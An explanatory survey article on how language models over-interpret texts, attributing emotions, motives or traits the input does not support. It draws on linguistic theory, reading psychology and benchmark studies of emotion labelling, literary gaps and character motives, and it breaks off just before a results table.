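# Over-interpretation by language models: inferred properties and emotions that the text does not support

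## What it means to read more into a text than it supports

Over-interpretation is the error of stating as true or likely a specific property, mood, emotion, motive or cause that the input does not support. Under-interpretation is the opposite error of missing an inference that the input does support. People use large language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next words in a text, to summarise, classify and interpret other texts. When asked about a character's mood or an author's purpose in a short passage, a model will often give a specific answer even when nothing in the passage could settle the question.

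Whether a reading over-interprets a text depends on what counts as support. An invented sentence shows the range of support a text can give: "Mara put the cup down and looked out of the window."

| Degree of support | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Mara put the cup down. | These words are in the sentence. |
| Follows | Mara had been holding the cup. | Nobody can put a thing down without first having hold of it. |
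| Strongly suggested | Mara put the cup down first and looked out afterwards. | English speakers usually list actions in the order in which they happened. |
| Merely compatible | Mara was sad. | The sentence leaves room for sadness, and just as much room for boredom or an interest in the weather. |
| Contradicted | Mara never let go of the cup. | Putting a cup down means letting go of it. |

Over-interpretation means asserting something that is merely compatible with the text, such as Mara's sadness, as though the text suggested it. The mistake is easy to make because people who gaze out of windows in films and novels are often sad or waiting for somebody, and readers who have seen this many times come to expect it. But that expectation comes from other stories, and nothing in the sentence about Mara supports it.

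How firmly someone states a claim also matters. "Mara may be sad, or may be checking the weather" goes no further than the sentence allows. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models explain ambiguous social behaviour, grades each explanation as possible, as likely or preferred, or as highly certain, with weights of one third, two thirds and one. An unsupported reading becomes an over-interpretation once the model calls it likely. A model can also over-interpret while using cautious words. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretive closure as resolving an ambiguous situation into a more definite account than the evidence allows, and one route to it is an answer that gives a single favoured reading surrounded by words like "maybe".

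### Entailment, implicature and elaboration

Linguists and philosophers have older names for parts of this scale. A sentence entails a statement if the statement cannot be false while the sentence is true. The sentence about Mara entails that she had been holding the cup. An implicature is something that a speaker means without saying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." She means that she isn't going, and Alan will understand this, although her words do not entail it. Barb could cancel the implicature without contradicting herself by adding that she might be able to leave early. Entailments normally cannot be cancelled this way. The order of Mara's two actions can be, since a narrator could add "though not in that order".

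Implicatures depend on context. If Alan had asked what Barb was doing today, the same four words could have meant only that she was going to work. A remark quoted without the rest of the conversation may therefore no longer support a conclusion that its original audience was right to draw.

An elaborative inference is something a reader adds from general knowledge, although the text is coherent without it. If a text mentions Mara's cup but not its contents, a reader who pictures tea in it has made an elaborative inference. Assuming that the cup has a bottom is also an elaborative inference, but a much safer one. The term therefore describes an inference's role in reading, not how well the text supports it.

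Computer scientists have turned similar distinctions into a task called natural language inference, in which a model labels the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, usually as entailment, contradiction or neutral. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) splits entailment into explicit entailment, which follows from the wording and grammar, and implied entailment, which takes a further step of logic, world knowledge or conversational sense. In one premise, Alex is at a supermarket checkout, curses himself for forgetting his bag and tells the clerk that he needs to buy one. The premise explicitly entails that Alex needs to purchase a bag, and it implies that the shop does not give bags away. The hypothesis that the cashier is middle-aged is neutral, and the hypothesis that Alex remembered his bag is a contradiction. In these terms, over-interpretation means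 treating a neutral hypothesis as an implied one.

The border between those two labels is hard to draw. In another of their examples, Jeanette reluctantly files a complaint with the homeowners' association after many attempts to settle a noise problem with her neighbour. Havaldar and colleagues label as implied the statement that Jeanette feels bad neighbours should be held accountable for disruptive behaviour. She may feel that way, but she may also just want some sleep, and a stricter reader would call the statement neutral. Any count of over-interpretations depends on judgements like this one.

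Going beyond the literal content of a text can be justified. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (Pi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts analyses of interviews, documents and similar records by how much they add to that content. A descriptive analysis restates the record, a categorical one groups it under themes, an interpretive one draws out unstated goals or meanings, and a theoretical one rereads it through an outside framework. The more an analysis adds, the stronger the justification it needs. For interpretive analyses, Pi and colleagues ask whether cues in the material justify the inference and whether it stays stable under alternative readings. The inference that Mara is sad fails both tests, because the sentence reads just as well if she is bored.

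### What human readers add

People also infer things that a text doesn't state, and could hardly follow a story otherwise. Psychologists have long argued about which inferences readers make unprompted. *Discourse Comprehension* (Graesser, Millis and Zwaan, 1997) illustrates the dispute with a fairy tale in which a dragon is dragging off a girl when a hero arrives and fights it. A reader might infer the hero's motive (to rescue the girl), a cause of the fight (the girl was frightened), a means (the hero threw a spear), a consequence (the hero married the girl) or a static property (the dragon had scales).

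On the minimalist account (McKoon and Ratcliff, 1992), readers routinely make only those inferences that rest on quickly available information or that they need to connect neighbouring sentences. Of the items on the list, they might consistently infer only the girl's fright. The rest are elaborations, which readers produce only when they have some special goal. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994), in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension*, defend a constructionist account instead, on which readers try to build a coherent picture of the situation and to explain why things happen in it. Such readers infer the rescue motive as well as the fright, because both help explain why the hero fights, but they mostly don't infer the spear, the wedding or the scales.

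Experimenters can test these predictions by interrupting people after the second sentence and asking them to read a single word aloud, such as "rescue" or "scales". A reader who names the word faster here than in an unrelated context has presumably already made the inference. Graesser and colleagues report in a review that such experiments favour the constructionists, since readers infer motives more than means and causes more than consequences. Although Graesser is a party to the dispute, he and his colleagues suspect that the minimalist account is right when people read very fast, know little about the subject or face a text without an overall thread, and that the constructionist account is right for leisurely reading of a coherent text. *Minimalism versus constructionism*, a reply to McKoon and Ratcliff, argues that the opposition is a false dichotomy, since linking one sentence to the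 next often depends on the processes that constructionists describe.

Whether readers make an inference depends as much on their purpose as on the type of inference. *Causal Inferences and World Knowledge*, by Noordman, Vonk and colleagues, describes experiments in which people read that chlorine compounds make good propellants for spray cans because they react with almost no other substance. To see why that "because" is justified, a reader has to infer that a propellant must not react with the product in the can. People new to the subject did not make this inference in ordinary reading, but they did when the experimenters had first asked them how spray cans work. The experiment shows that a question can prompt an inference that reading alone would not, though this inference was sound, so the result is not evidence that questions lead to unsupported ones. Language models nearly always have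 a question or an instruction to respond to when they process a text.

Readers also infer characters' feelings. *Assessing the automaticity of moral processing* describes stories that Gernsbacher and colleagues wrote to test this. In one, a woman on her weekly visit to a nursing home learns that a resident has died, and the closing sentence mentions either her sadness or her joy. Readers who have already inferred sadness should read the matching sentence faster. *The Functional Role of the Periphery in Emotional Language Comprehension* cites research in which readers inferred emotions from characters' actions as readily as from explicit emotional information. According to *From Abstract Symbols to Emotional (In-)Sights*, though, the emotions that readers infer tend to be rather general. "Mara was sad" is poorly supported because her actions fit almost any state of mind, not because the sentence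 reports only actions. The death in the nursing home, by contrast, gives the reader a reason to expect sadness. An answer such as "wistful regret" is more specific than what people usually infer and has less evidence to support it.

### Why an unsupported claim need not be false

Over-interpretation differs from factual error because one checks for it by comparing a claim with the input rather than with the world. Suppose we learn on the next page of the story that Mara has just lost her brother. "Mara was sad" is then true, but it was still a guess, because the one sentence in the input gave no more reason to expect grief than boredom. A model can also read a document correctly and give a wrong answer, for example by repeating a misprinted date.

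Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, define epistemic overreach as an explanation that implies more than the available evidence can justify. On their account, such an explanation need not contain an obviously false claim. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, make a related distinction between over-interpretation and fabrication, such as an invented quotation, in answers to journalists' questions about documents. A model over-interprets when it adds a plausible characterisation with no basis in the text, for example by describing an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in the article indicates its audience. Hagar and colleagues consider such additions harder to spot than wrong names or dates because they sound right.

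A plausible guess that is right more often than not can be useful, as long as the reader knows it is a guess. But if the model would have given the same answer without the passage, the answer carries no information about the passage. Such an answer matches the model's prior, which is what the model would guess from patterns in its training data before seeing the input.

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) devised a way to detect when a model answers from its prior. They started with premises that entail a conclusion, such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", which entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They then kept the names in each premise but replaced the relation between them with a random one, as in "George Bush resided in Texas". The conclusion is just as familiar, but the premise no longer supports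 it, so if a model still answers that the conclusion follows, the new premise cannot justify that answer.

### Counting over-interpretations

The random-premise test works because the correct answer is nearly always "this does not follow", so a yes is nearly always a false positive. In general, a model produces a false positive when it reports an emotion, motive or property and the reference answer is that there is none. False positives measure over-interpretation, while under-interpretation is measured by false negatives, where the model misses an emotion, motive or property that the reference answer includes.

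Two standard ratios combine these counts. Imagine a test of 200 passages, 100 of which support an emotion while 100 support none. A model names the right emotion for 90 of the supporting passages, reports nothing for the other 10, and names an emotion for 30 of the passages that support none. Recall is the share of the emotions there to be found that the model finds:

recall = 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%

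Precision is the share of the model's reports that are correct:

precision = 90 / (90 + 30) = 75%

The model makes a claim on 30 of the 100 unanswerable questions, so its unsupported-claim rate is 30%.

If the same model is tested on 20 passages that support an emotion and 180 that do not, then at the same rates it will correctly report an emotion 18 times and falsely report one 54 times. Its precision falls to 18 out of 72, or 25%. Low precision may come from a model that infers emotions too readily, from a test in which few passages support an emotion, or from both, so the unsupported-claim rate is worth reporting separately. When a test has several emotion labels, a model that answers "anger" where the passage supports sadness commits both a false positive for anger and a false negative for sadness.

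A test of over-interpretation needs some items whose correct answer is that nothing can be inferred. If every passage supported some emotion, nobody could calculate an unsupported-claim rate, and a model that always named an emotion would never be penalized for it. *Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) includes such items in a test of body language and labels them "invalid". In these clips, a gesture is visible but points to no particular state of mind. A test also needs items that do support an inference, because otherwise a model could get full marks by always answering that the input does not settle the question.

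Good items of this sort take work to make. When McKenna and colleagues checked their random premises by hand, 9.6% entailed the conclusion by accident. Situations with several possible readings need different care, because the model may list the possibilities but should not pick one. Yuan and colleagues accept a scenario only if the behaviour in it has more than one plausible interpretation, nobody can verify the person's intention at that moment, and the choice of interpretation would change how one understands the relationship or what one does next.

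The prompt, the text given to the model, also affects the count. "What is Mara feeling?" presupposes that there is an answer. McKenna and colleagues instead put each premise and conclusion into a fixed template and ask the model to choose between entailment, neutral and contradiction. The model can therefore answer "neutral" when the premise neither supports nor contradicts the conclusion.

Longer answers do not fit a fixed set of choices, so a person or a model has to decide which of their claims the input supports. People can do this, but they elaborate as they read and may overlook a familiar embellishment. For thousands of answers, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, usually against a written rubric. Fong and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both use one and compare its scores with human judgements. That comparison is necessary because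 a judge that has learned the same associations about people at windows as the model it scores may accept the unsupported claim that Mara is sad.

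## Emotion labels for short online comments

GoEmotions (Demszky et al., 2020) is a dataset of 58,011 English Reddit comments. Three to five people labelled each comment with one or more of 27 emotions, such as gratitude, annoyance and relief, or with "neutral" if they saw no emotion. The neutral comments are one of the largest collections of texts that people have judged to express no emotion. Researchers now use the dataset to compare models' labels with people's.

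GoEmotions presents each short comment without the conversation it came from. *Emo Pillars* (Shvets, 2025) shows how much this can matter with the comment "I am literally crying yarr". A small classifier given only those words scored sadness at 0.99 and anger at 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second classifier was also told that the writer had watched a video of a musical performance and was replying to someone who had described the thrill of being in the crowd. It scored joy at 0.96 and sadness at 0.05. The writer is crying, but people cry from both grief and delight, and the comment alone doesn't show which this is.

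People also have little to go on when they label a one-line comment. Shvets cites an agreement score of 0.293 for the GoEmotions annotators, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Only 13.6% of the comments got the same emotion from all of their annotators. Shvets also points out that more labels fit a comment when nobody knows its context, so a model that gives extra labels is not always wrong. But a model that answers "sadness, anger, grief" without offering them as alternatives asserts all three, even if the comment is merely compatible with each.

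### GPT-4 in 2024

In *Large Language Models on Fine-grained Emotion Detection Dataset with Data Augmentation* (2024), Wang, Su and colleagues gave 1,000 of the comments to GPT-4, then a leading model, and sorted its errors into three kinds.

One of these, which they call hallucination, is the use of labels outside the dataset's 28 categories. GPT-4 did this on 89 comments. For example, it labelled "10 life hacks you didn't know you needed in your life" with curiosity and "informative", which is not an emotion. The prompt told GPT-4 to use "the given 28 categories", but the printed version does not list them, so I would not read much into the count of 89.

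Over-labelling was far more common. GPT-4 gave more labels than the reference answer on 812 of the 1,000 comments. According to Wang and colleagues, it had usually found the right label and added one close to it in meaning. If so, many of the 812 are harmless, since an angry person is normally annoyed as well. This account is hard to square with GPT-4's average recall of 16.9% across the emotions, though, because a model that usually includes the right label should do much better. (The average gives rare emotions as much weight as common ones, which may explain part of the discrepancy.)

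Wang and colleagues use the term over-interpretation for cases like "Ask him out for a drink," which GPT-4 labeled "desire" and "optimism" although the reference label is neutral. The writer is giving advice, so any desire is more likely the recipient's, and people can suggest a drink without expecting it to go well. They say that such errors happened often but do not count them.

### How often models answer "neutral"

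In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the missing numbers for four newer, small models. They listed all 28 labels in the prompt, asked for every label that applied, and told the models to select "neutral" if the text expressed no specific emotion.

Each model labelled 2,000 comments 40 times each, at several settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into an answer. Repeating the question turns a model's answers into rates. If 10 of the 40 answers for a comment include "neutral", the model's rate for neutral on that comment is 0.25. If two of three annotators chose neutral and the third chose annoyance, the human share for neutral is 0.67. The rate difference for a label is then:

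rate difference = model's average rate for the label − annotators' average share for the label

A negative difference for neutral means that the model assigns emotions to comments the annotators considered neutral more often than it makes the opposite mistake.

| Model | Neutral: rate difference | Neutral: per-text correlation | Disapproval: rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.122 | 0.295 | +0.182 |
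| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.038 | 0.193 | +0.156 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.143 | 0.177 | +0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.161 | 0.363 | +0.020 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B choose the neutral label much less often than the annotators do. Inoshita and colleagues group Claude Haiku 4.5 with these two models in their discussion, but it underuses neutral by a much smaller margin. All three models over-predict disapproval more than any other emotion. Qwen3-8B answers "neutral" too often, so over-interpretation is not universal even among small models.

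Inoshita and colleagues scale the annotators' shares to add up to one for each comment, whereas a model's rates seem to count every label it gives. If both sides added up to one, each model's 28 differences would sum to zero. Instead, they sum to about +0.57 for GPT-5.4-mini, +0.76 for Claude, +1.00 for Llama and +0.12 for Qwen, which implies that the models gave roughly 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 1.1 labels per answer. Some of the surplus disapproval may therefore be a second label next to a correct one. The shortfall in neutral is harder to explain this way, because extra labels can only raise a model's rates and the scaling can only lower the annotators' shares.

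The rate difference also doesn't show which comments a model gets wrong, since a model could label the right proportion of comments neutral while picking them at random. The table therefore includes the per-text correlation, which compares a ranking of the comments by how many annotators chose neutral with a ranking by how often the model did. The correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Claude's average rate for neutral is nearly right, but its correlation is only 0.193, so it often labels comments as emotional when annotators chose neutral, and as neutral when they chose an emotion. Qwen overuses neutral but has the highest correlation of the four models.

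All of these correlations are low compared with those for gratitude, which run from 0.632 to 0.760. Grateful people tend to write "thank". Inoshita and colleagues score each label on how explicitly the wording of its comments signals it, and models and people tend to agree more closely on labels with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.51 across the 28 labels). Neutral is among the five lowest-scoring labels, which makes sense because people have no specific word to show that they feel nothing in particular.

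### Correcting the rates afterwards

Inoshita and colleagues also tried calibration, which here means adjusting a model's rates after it has answered, using a set of comments with human labels as a guide. They measured success with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions p and q:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. The result is 0 if p and q are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. If every annotator calls a comment neutral, while a model's answers are half neutral and half annoyance, the result is 0.31.

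The study compared three methods. Temperature scaling sharpens or flattens all of a model's rates by a single factor. Bias correction subtracts the average amount by which the model's rate for each label exceeds the share of annotators who chose it. Isotonic regression fits a separate curve for each label, from the model's rate to the annotators' share. The only constraint is that the curve never slopes downwards. If the annotators' share for disapproval averages 0.2 on comments where the model's rate is 0.8, the curve turns 0.8 into 0.2.

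Isotonic regression worked best for three of the models. It reduced the average divergence from 0.558 to 0.491 for GPT-5.4-mini (12.0%), from 0.587 to 0.518 for Claude (11.8%) and from 0.584 to 0.500 for Llama (14.4%). It made Qwen slightly worse, from 0.453 to 0.471. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model trained on GoEmotions itself, scored 0.299 without calibration.

I think the modest gains from calibration are to be expected, because a curve that never slopes downwards cannot reverse the order of two comments. If a model gives a neutral comment a higher disapproval score than a disapproving one, calibration will lower both scores without correcting their order. It can reduce how often the model labels comments as disapproving, but it adds no information about which comments express disapproval.

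### Words that bring a feeling with them

Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, suggest one reason why models label neutral comments as emotional: polarity association bias, a stereotyped link between a word or situation and a good or bad feeling. When they asked GPT-3.5 about the sentence "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow," it answered that the sentiment was negative because the writer was not looking forward to the new work or school week. The sentence expresses surprise but mentions neither work nor dread. GPT-3.5 apparently associated Monday with work and work with unhappiness.

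Chen and colleagues gave five models 12,748 comments that the GoEmotions annotators had labelled neutral and asked whether each was negative, neutral or positive. GPT-4-turbo called 71.6% of them positive or negative, mostly negative. The other four models did so for between 75.5% and 91.3%, and a classifier trained on GoEmotions did so for 21.0%. If the human labels are right, these percentages are the rates at which each system attributed a sentiment that the text does not support.

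I doubt that association explains the whole gap. Chen and colleagues also tested a RoBERTa classifier trained on tweets that people had labelled for sentiment. It misclassified 27.3% of neutral tweets but 57.2% of neutral GoEmotions comments. They take this as a sign that a bias from the model's original training resurfaces on unfamiliar text. The difference could equally mean that the two groups of annotators used "neutral" differently. A comment can criticise something without expressing emotion, and a sentiment classifier might reasonably label such a comment negative.

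Chen and colleagues' evidence about particular words is also suggestive at best. They sorted the neutral texts by the share of words from categories such as work, leisure and family, and checked whether the error rate rose with that share. One model more often misread texts as positive when they had more leisure words (a correlation of 0.74), and another more often misread texts as negative when they had more work words (0.77). But before calculating the correlation, they gave every text the average error rate of its group. This removes most of the variation between individual texts, so a high correlation does not mean that we can predict much about how a model will read a comment from a single work word. They also note that the correlations do not establish a cause.

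If models do infer feelings from topics, a prompt could tell them not to. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (Doan, Russo and De Francisci Morales, 2026) uses this approach on posts from a Reddit support group for people whose relatives or friends have come to believe in the QAnon conspiracy theory. Given that topic, sadness would be a good guess for almost any post. The prompt instructs GPT-4o-mini to report only emotions that the writer states or clearly implies about themselves, and not to infer emotions solely from the topic or context.

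On 100 posts, the model's labels agreed with those of two human annotators at an average of 0.6, on the same kind of chance-corrected scale as before. The model did much better than an emotion dictionary or a classifier trained on GoEmotions. Still, 0.6 leaves plenty of disagreement, and the figure does not separate emotions the model added from emotions it missed. The posts were at least 50 words long and usually told a story, so they offered more relevant detail than a one-line comment. We cannot tell how much the instruction helped without a run that leaves it out.

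### An emotion that is too specific

A model can also be right that a person feels something good and still say more than the text supports. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) shows this with CHIARO, a benchmark of 1,000 one-sentence scenes in which a single event pleases one person and upsets another. In one, a shop posts its raffle results, Maya wins the prize voucher, and the runner-up, Lena, argues with the staff. A language model wrote the scenes under instructions to avoid about 70 words and phrases that reveal feelings. Two people then labelled the scenes.

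The choices for the pleased person are joy, pride, relief, gratitude and excitement. The designers define relief as requiring an earlier threat or worry that has now passed, and add that without the threat "it is just joy". Maya's label is joy, because calling her relieved would imply an earlier worry that isn't in the scene.

GPT-5.5 scored highest of the seven models tested, but it chose relief far too often. Its recall for relief was 95.9% and its precision 42.2%. Relief is the reference label for 221 scenes, so the model must have chosen it about 500 times and been wrong in roughly 290 of them. It identified only 19.9% of the joy cases and 36.4% of the gratitude cases. The other six models also chose relief too often, and none reached 50% precision for it.

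Some of these errors are not clear over-interpretations. Many good outcomes in the scenes end a period of waiting, and a reader may fairly suppose that somebody waiting for an exam result or a decision was worried. The models' instructions do not include the designers' definition of relief, and the two annotators agreed less about joy than about any other emotion. Because models must choose from five pleasant emotions and have no neutral option, CHIARO cannot measure how often they report an emotion where there is none. But the errors lean heavily towards a label that implies an extra event in the past, and seven models from five developers made them.

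### Are the human labels at fault?

Apart from CHIARO and the QAnon posts, the results so far depend mainly on labels from the GoEmotions annotators, who had to choose among 28 options for one comment after another. Tired annotators might well have defaulted to "neutral". If many did, the models' lower rate of "neutral" labels would partly reflect emotions that the annotators overlooked.

In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) tested the human labels in three emotion datasets, including GoEmotions. They had GPT-4 label 500 texts from each dataset and set aside those where it refused to answer or matched the human labels exactly. For the remaining 990 texts, 59 people saw both sets of labels without being told which was which. These evaluators preferred GPT-4's labels 62% of the time overall and 66.4% of the time on GoEmotions.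 They also rated 24.3% of the human labels as more inaccurate than accurate, compared with 15.1% of GPT-4's.

This is good evidence that the human labels contain many errors, and that a model's score against them can understate its ability. It also affects how to interpret the 2024 result from Wang and colleagues, who counted every difference from the human labels as GPT-4's mistake. Here too, the two sets of labels usually differed, with GPT-4 giving exactly the same labels as the annotators for only 48 of the 486 GoEmotions comments it agreed to label.

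The evaluators' preference for GPT-4's labels is weaker evidence that GPT-4 does not over-interpret. Niu and colleagues oversampled texts with rare emotions, which left fewer of the neutral comments where over-interpretation would be easiest to see. The evaluators could also be wrong, and they often disagreed. Even when all three evaluators of a text were confident that they could describe its emotion, they all preferred the same set of labels only 40.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They may also have preferred fuller descriptions regardless of accuracy, since human readers elaborate too. Dialect may explain part of the preference, because the GoEmotions annotators were English speakers from India, according to Wang and colleagues, while Niu and colleagues recruited native speakers of American English.

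The prompt may also matter. Niu and colleagues told GPT-4 to select only emotions that it was "reasonably confident" the text expressed, and to reply "neutral" if no emotion was clear. Wang and colleagues gave no such instruction. Requiring more evidence for each label should reduce unsupported ones, but Niu and colleagues did not test the wording separately. In another experiment, they used nearly the opposite instruction, and GPT-4 went through the emotions one at a time and answered "yes" unless it was certain that an emotion was absent. In a small trial, this produced more labels and missed fewer emotions. They also changed the format of the prompt, so the wording may not fully explain the result.

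The best check I know of on the human labels is to look at comments on which the annotators were unanimous. A label is less likely to be careless when everyone who read the comment chose it independently. Inoshita and colleagues found that the four models diverged less from the annotators on these comments than on disputed ones, but their average divergence was still between 0.31 and 0.56. RoBERTa's was 0.10, although it may have seen some of the comments in training. Part of the models' divergence will come from extra labels, since a model that always gives the right label together with one wrong one also scores 0.31. Errors in the human labels therefore probably account for some of the gap between models and people, but models also add or substitute emotions where all the annotators agreed.

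## Moods, traits and motives in passages of fiction

Writers of fiction often leave things out so that readers will work them out or go on wondering, whereas people who post short comments online usually do so because they expect other readers to know them already. The German literary theorist Wolfgang Iser called such an omission a *Leerstelle*, or gap, and described reading as continually using what we have read to form expectations about what comes next. Authors expect readers to go beyond the words on the page, so a model that does the same over-interprets only if the passage does not permit its reading.

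In Arthur Schnitzler's short story "Amerika", the narrator arrives in America alone and remembers Anna, his lover many years before, and how "America" became their private name for the skin behind her ear. He no longer knows where a letter would reach her. Something must have ended the affair, but the story never explains what. Anna may have left him, he may have left her, or other people may have come between them.

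*Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models* (Pichler and Pagel, 2026) tests whether models recognise gaps in this story and in Wolfgang Borchert's "Das Brot". Pichler and Pagel define a gap as a missing relation between things that the text states. Anna's shoe size is not a gap, because nothing in the story raises the question. They wrote 60 statements about each story and asked four models to label each one true, false or not articulated. The narrator describes Anna's curls, so "Anna has curly hair" is true and "Anna has straight hair" is false. The correct label for "Anna left the first-person narrator" is "not articulated", so a model that calls it true is over-interpreting.

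They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached an F1 of 0.752 on Schnitzler and 0.783 on Borchert, averaged over the three labels. On tasks where every statement was either true or false, its best scores averaged 0.918. Gaps were clearly harder for it, but F1 penalizes both filling a gap and treating a stated fact as a gap, so it is impossible to tell from these scores which error was more common.

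Explaining Iser's idea in the prompt raised Gemini's score on the Schnitzler story from 0.54 to 0.75 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.41 to 0.02 or less. A model that gave every statement the same label would score about 0.17, so Claude was probably giving answers outside the three permitted labels. If so, its low score is weak evidence of how it interpreted the story.

Whether a statement about a story goes too far depends partly on the background that a reader may assume. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that facts about the real world, or the shared beliefs of the author's community, can also be true in a fiction. "Amerika" never names the Emperor of Austria-Hungary, but Schnitzler's first readers would have taken for granted that he was called Franz Joseph. When Pichler and Pagel tested Gemini 3 Flash on the two stories, it scored 1.000 and 0.986 when only the text counted,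 and between 0.841 and 0.916 when background facts or beliefs counted as well.

### "Drop the lore man"

A passage can also permit two incompatible readings. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one speaker needs to provide "a ton of backstory" and the other replies, "Drop the lore man." The model has to explain the reply's implicit meaning. "Drop" can mean "share", as when a band drops an album, or "leave out", as when someone drops a subject.

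DeepSeek R1 answered that the second speaker did not want to hear the backstory "at all", and described the speaker as impatient and uninterested. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took the reply to mean "Go ahead and tell me everything" and described the same speaker as friendly and receptive. Both models inferred a definite intention from an ambiguous verb, then inferred a mood from that intention. The ideal answer includes both readings, because the exchange has no tone of voice or next line to show which is right.

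Gemini's answer is easier to defend than DeepSeek's. It mentioned the other meaning of "drop" before rejecting it, and a reader who knows the slang might find "tell me" strongly suggested. The question also asks what the speaker "is" implicitly saying, which invites a single answer. This is a linguistics question, but the same problem comes up in fiction whenever an author gives a line of dialogue without describing how the character speaks it.

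LALA, published in October 2026, has 236 such questions. Seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars wrote the questions and an ideal answer to each. Six of them then scored the answers of 17 models as 0, 1 or 2, and a model's overall score is the percentage of available points it earned. Claude Fable 5 came first with 72.3%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 49.1%. Only one assessor scored each answer, and the assessors could see the models' names. The ranking barely changed when GPT-5.6 Sol judged answers to reworded questions, but Sol was also given the names.

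The 17 models averaged 45.3% on logic and 35.1% on literary analysis. Their lowest average among the 27 categories was 25.4%, on questions with misleading premises or deliberately altered wording. Foster and colleagues found that models often gave a familiar interpretation without checking it against the text. One question quotes Othello's speech beginning "Excellent wretch!" and asks how it demonstrates his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. Othello has no suspicions at that point in the play, and "wretch" was a term of endearment. But he is famous for his jealousy, so a model could easily read it into the speech.

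However, LALA's scores do not measure over-interpretation. When Sol graded the literary answers on separate criteria, they earned 83.7% for relevance but only 27.6% for covering the points in the ideal answer, so omissions were a large part of the problem. All 17 models scored zero on a question that rewrote Hamlet's soliloquy in the style of a chatbot because they under-interpreted it. None adequately explained how the new style turned the speech into a parody. Sol made a different mistake on the same passage, treating it as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offering crisis advice. A developer may prefer that a model err in this direction, but the task was to analyse the style of a reworked speech from a play.

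An LLM judge can miss an over-interpretation, as another question shows. Rob, who is wearing a bright blue shirt, gives Jane a gardener's phone number from memory. She asks where he got "this number", and he replies that he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. GPT-OSS 120B explained that Rob had bought a vinyl record, and that the number he gave Jane belonged to a track on it about a gardener. The text mentions no record or music. Qwen3 14B, acting as a judge, gave this explanation full marks even though it had been given the ideal answer, while Sol gave it zero.

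### Characters' motives as a story unfolds

*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, July 2026) counts errors in both directions. The benchmark has 1,000 stories told in pictures and text, and covers 4,023 actions by their characters. For each action, a model receives the story up to that point and answers four questions about why the character acted. Two questions use eight needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, such as safety and esteem, and the other two use sixteen desires from a theory by Steven Reiss, such as curiosity and status. More than one motive can be correct.

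In one story, Debbie sits alone at a formal dinner and reaches for a phone. The first reference answer is that she is curious and wants new information. The phone then shows a photograph of several people, and the reference answer changes to her wanting to feel close to her loved ones. Chung and colleagues intend this to test whether models revise their reading. But Debbie may equally have wanted to know the time or hoped for a message, so the first reference answer is arguably an over-interpretation too. Every question has at least one correct motive, so the benchmark can show that models add motives to the reference answer but, like CHIARO, cannot give an unsupported-claim rate.

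Models added a great many. Nemotron-Nano-12B, the most extreme case, produced more than 31,000 false positives and about 7,000 false negatives. Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemini-3-Flash had nearly three times as many false positives as false negatives. A simple identity helps to interpret these figures:

false positives − false negatives = motives the model gave − motives in the reference answers

Nemotron thus gave about 24,000 more motives than the reference answers contain, or roughly 1.5 too many for each of the 16,092 questions. Swapping a right motive for a wrong one adds one false positive and one false negative, so the surplus of false positives must come from choosing too many motives. GPT-4 similarly gave too many emotion labels to Reddit comments.

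The question format does not make this unavoidable. Three graduate students answered the same questions, and their majority answer was far closer to the reference than the models' answers were. On the questions that describe Reiss's desires in terms of the scene, the students' majority answer matched the reference set of motives exactly 63.9% of the time, compared with 30.7% for the best model. However, the people who wrote the reference answers were also graduate students in computer science, so the two groups may share habits of interpretation that other readers lack.

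Chung and colleagues think errors grow as a story gets longer, because models fail to discard earlier cues that no longer matter. Their results support this only weakly. Grok's F1 was 54.6% on stories of up to five pictures, 55.6% on those of six to nine and 54.5% on longer ones. Most models' scores did decline more steadily beyond 13 pictures, but long stories may differ from short ones in other ways.

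A more direct test removed up to three earlier pieces of the story while keeping the action and the answer options the same. If old cues were producing the extra motives, removing them should have raised the models' scores. The average F1 of five models went from 44.8% with the full story to 44.0% with three pieces missing, and Grok's fell by 3.4 points. The experiment covered only 150 actions, and old cues may lie further back than three pieces, but it gives no sign that a shorter story would have stopped the models from adding motives.

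Removing the pictures had a much larger effect on some models. The table compares the full stories with a text-only version that includes captions. "Exact match" is the share of questions on which a model gave exactly the right set of motives, while F1 also gives credit for partly correct sets.

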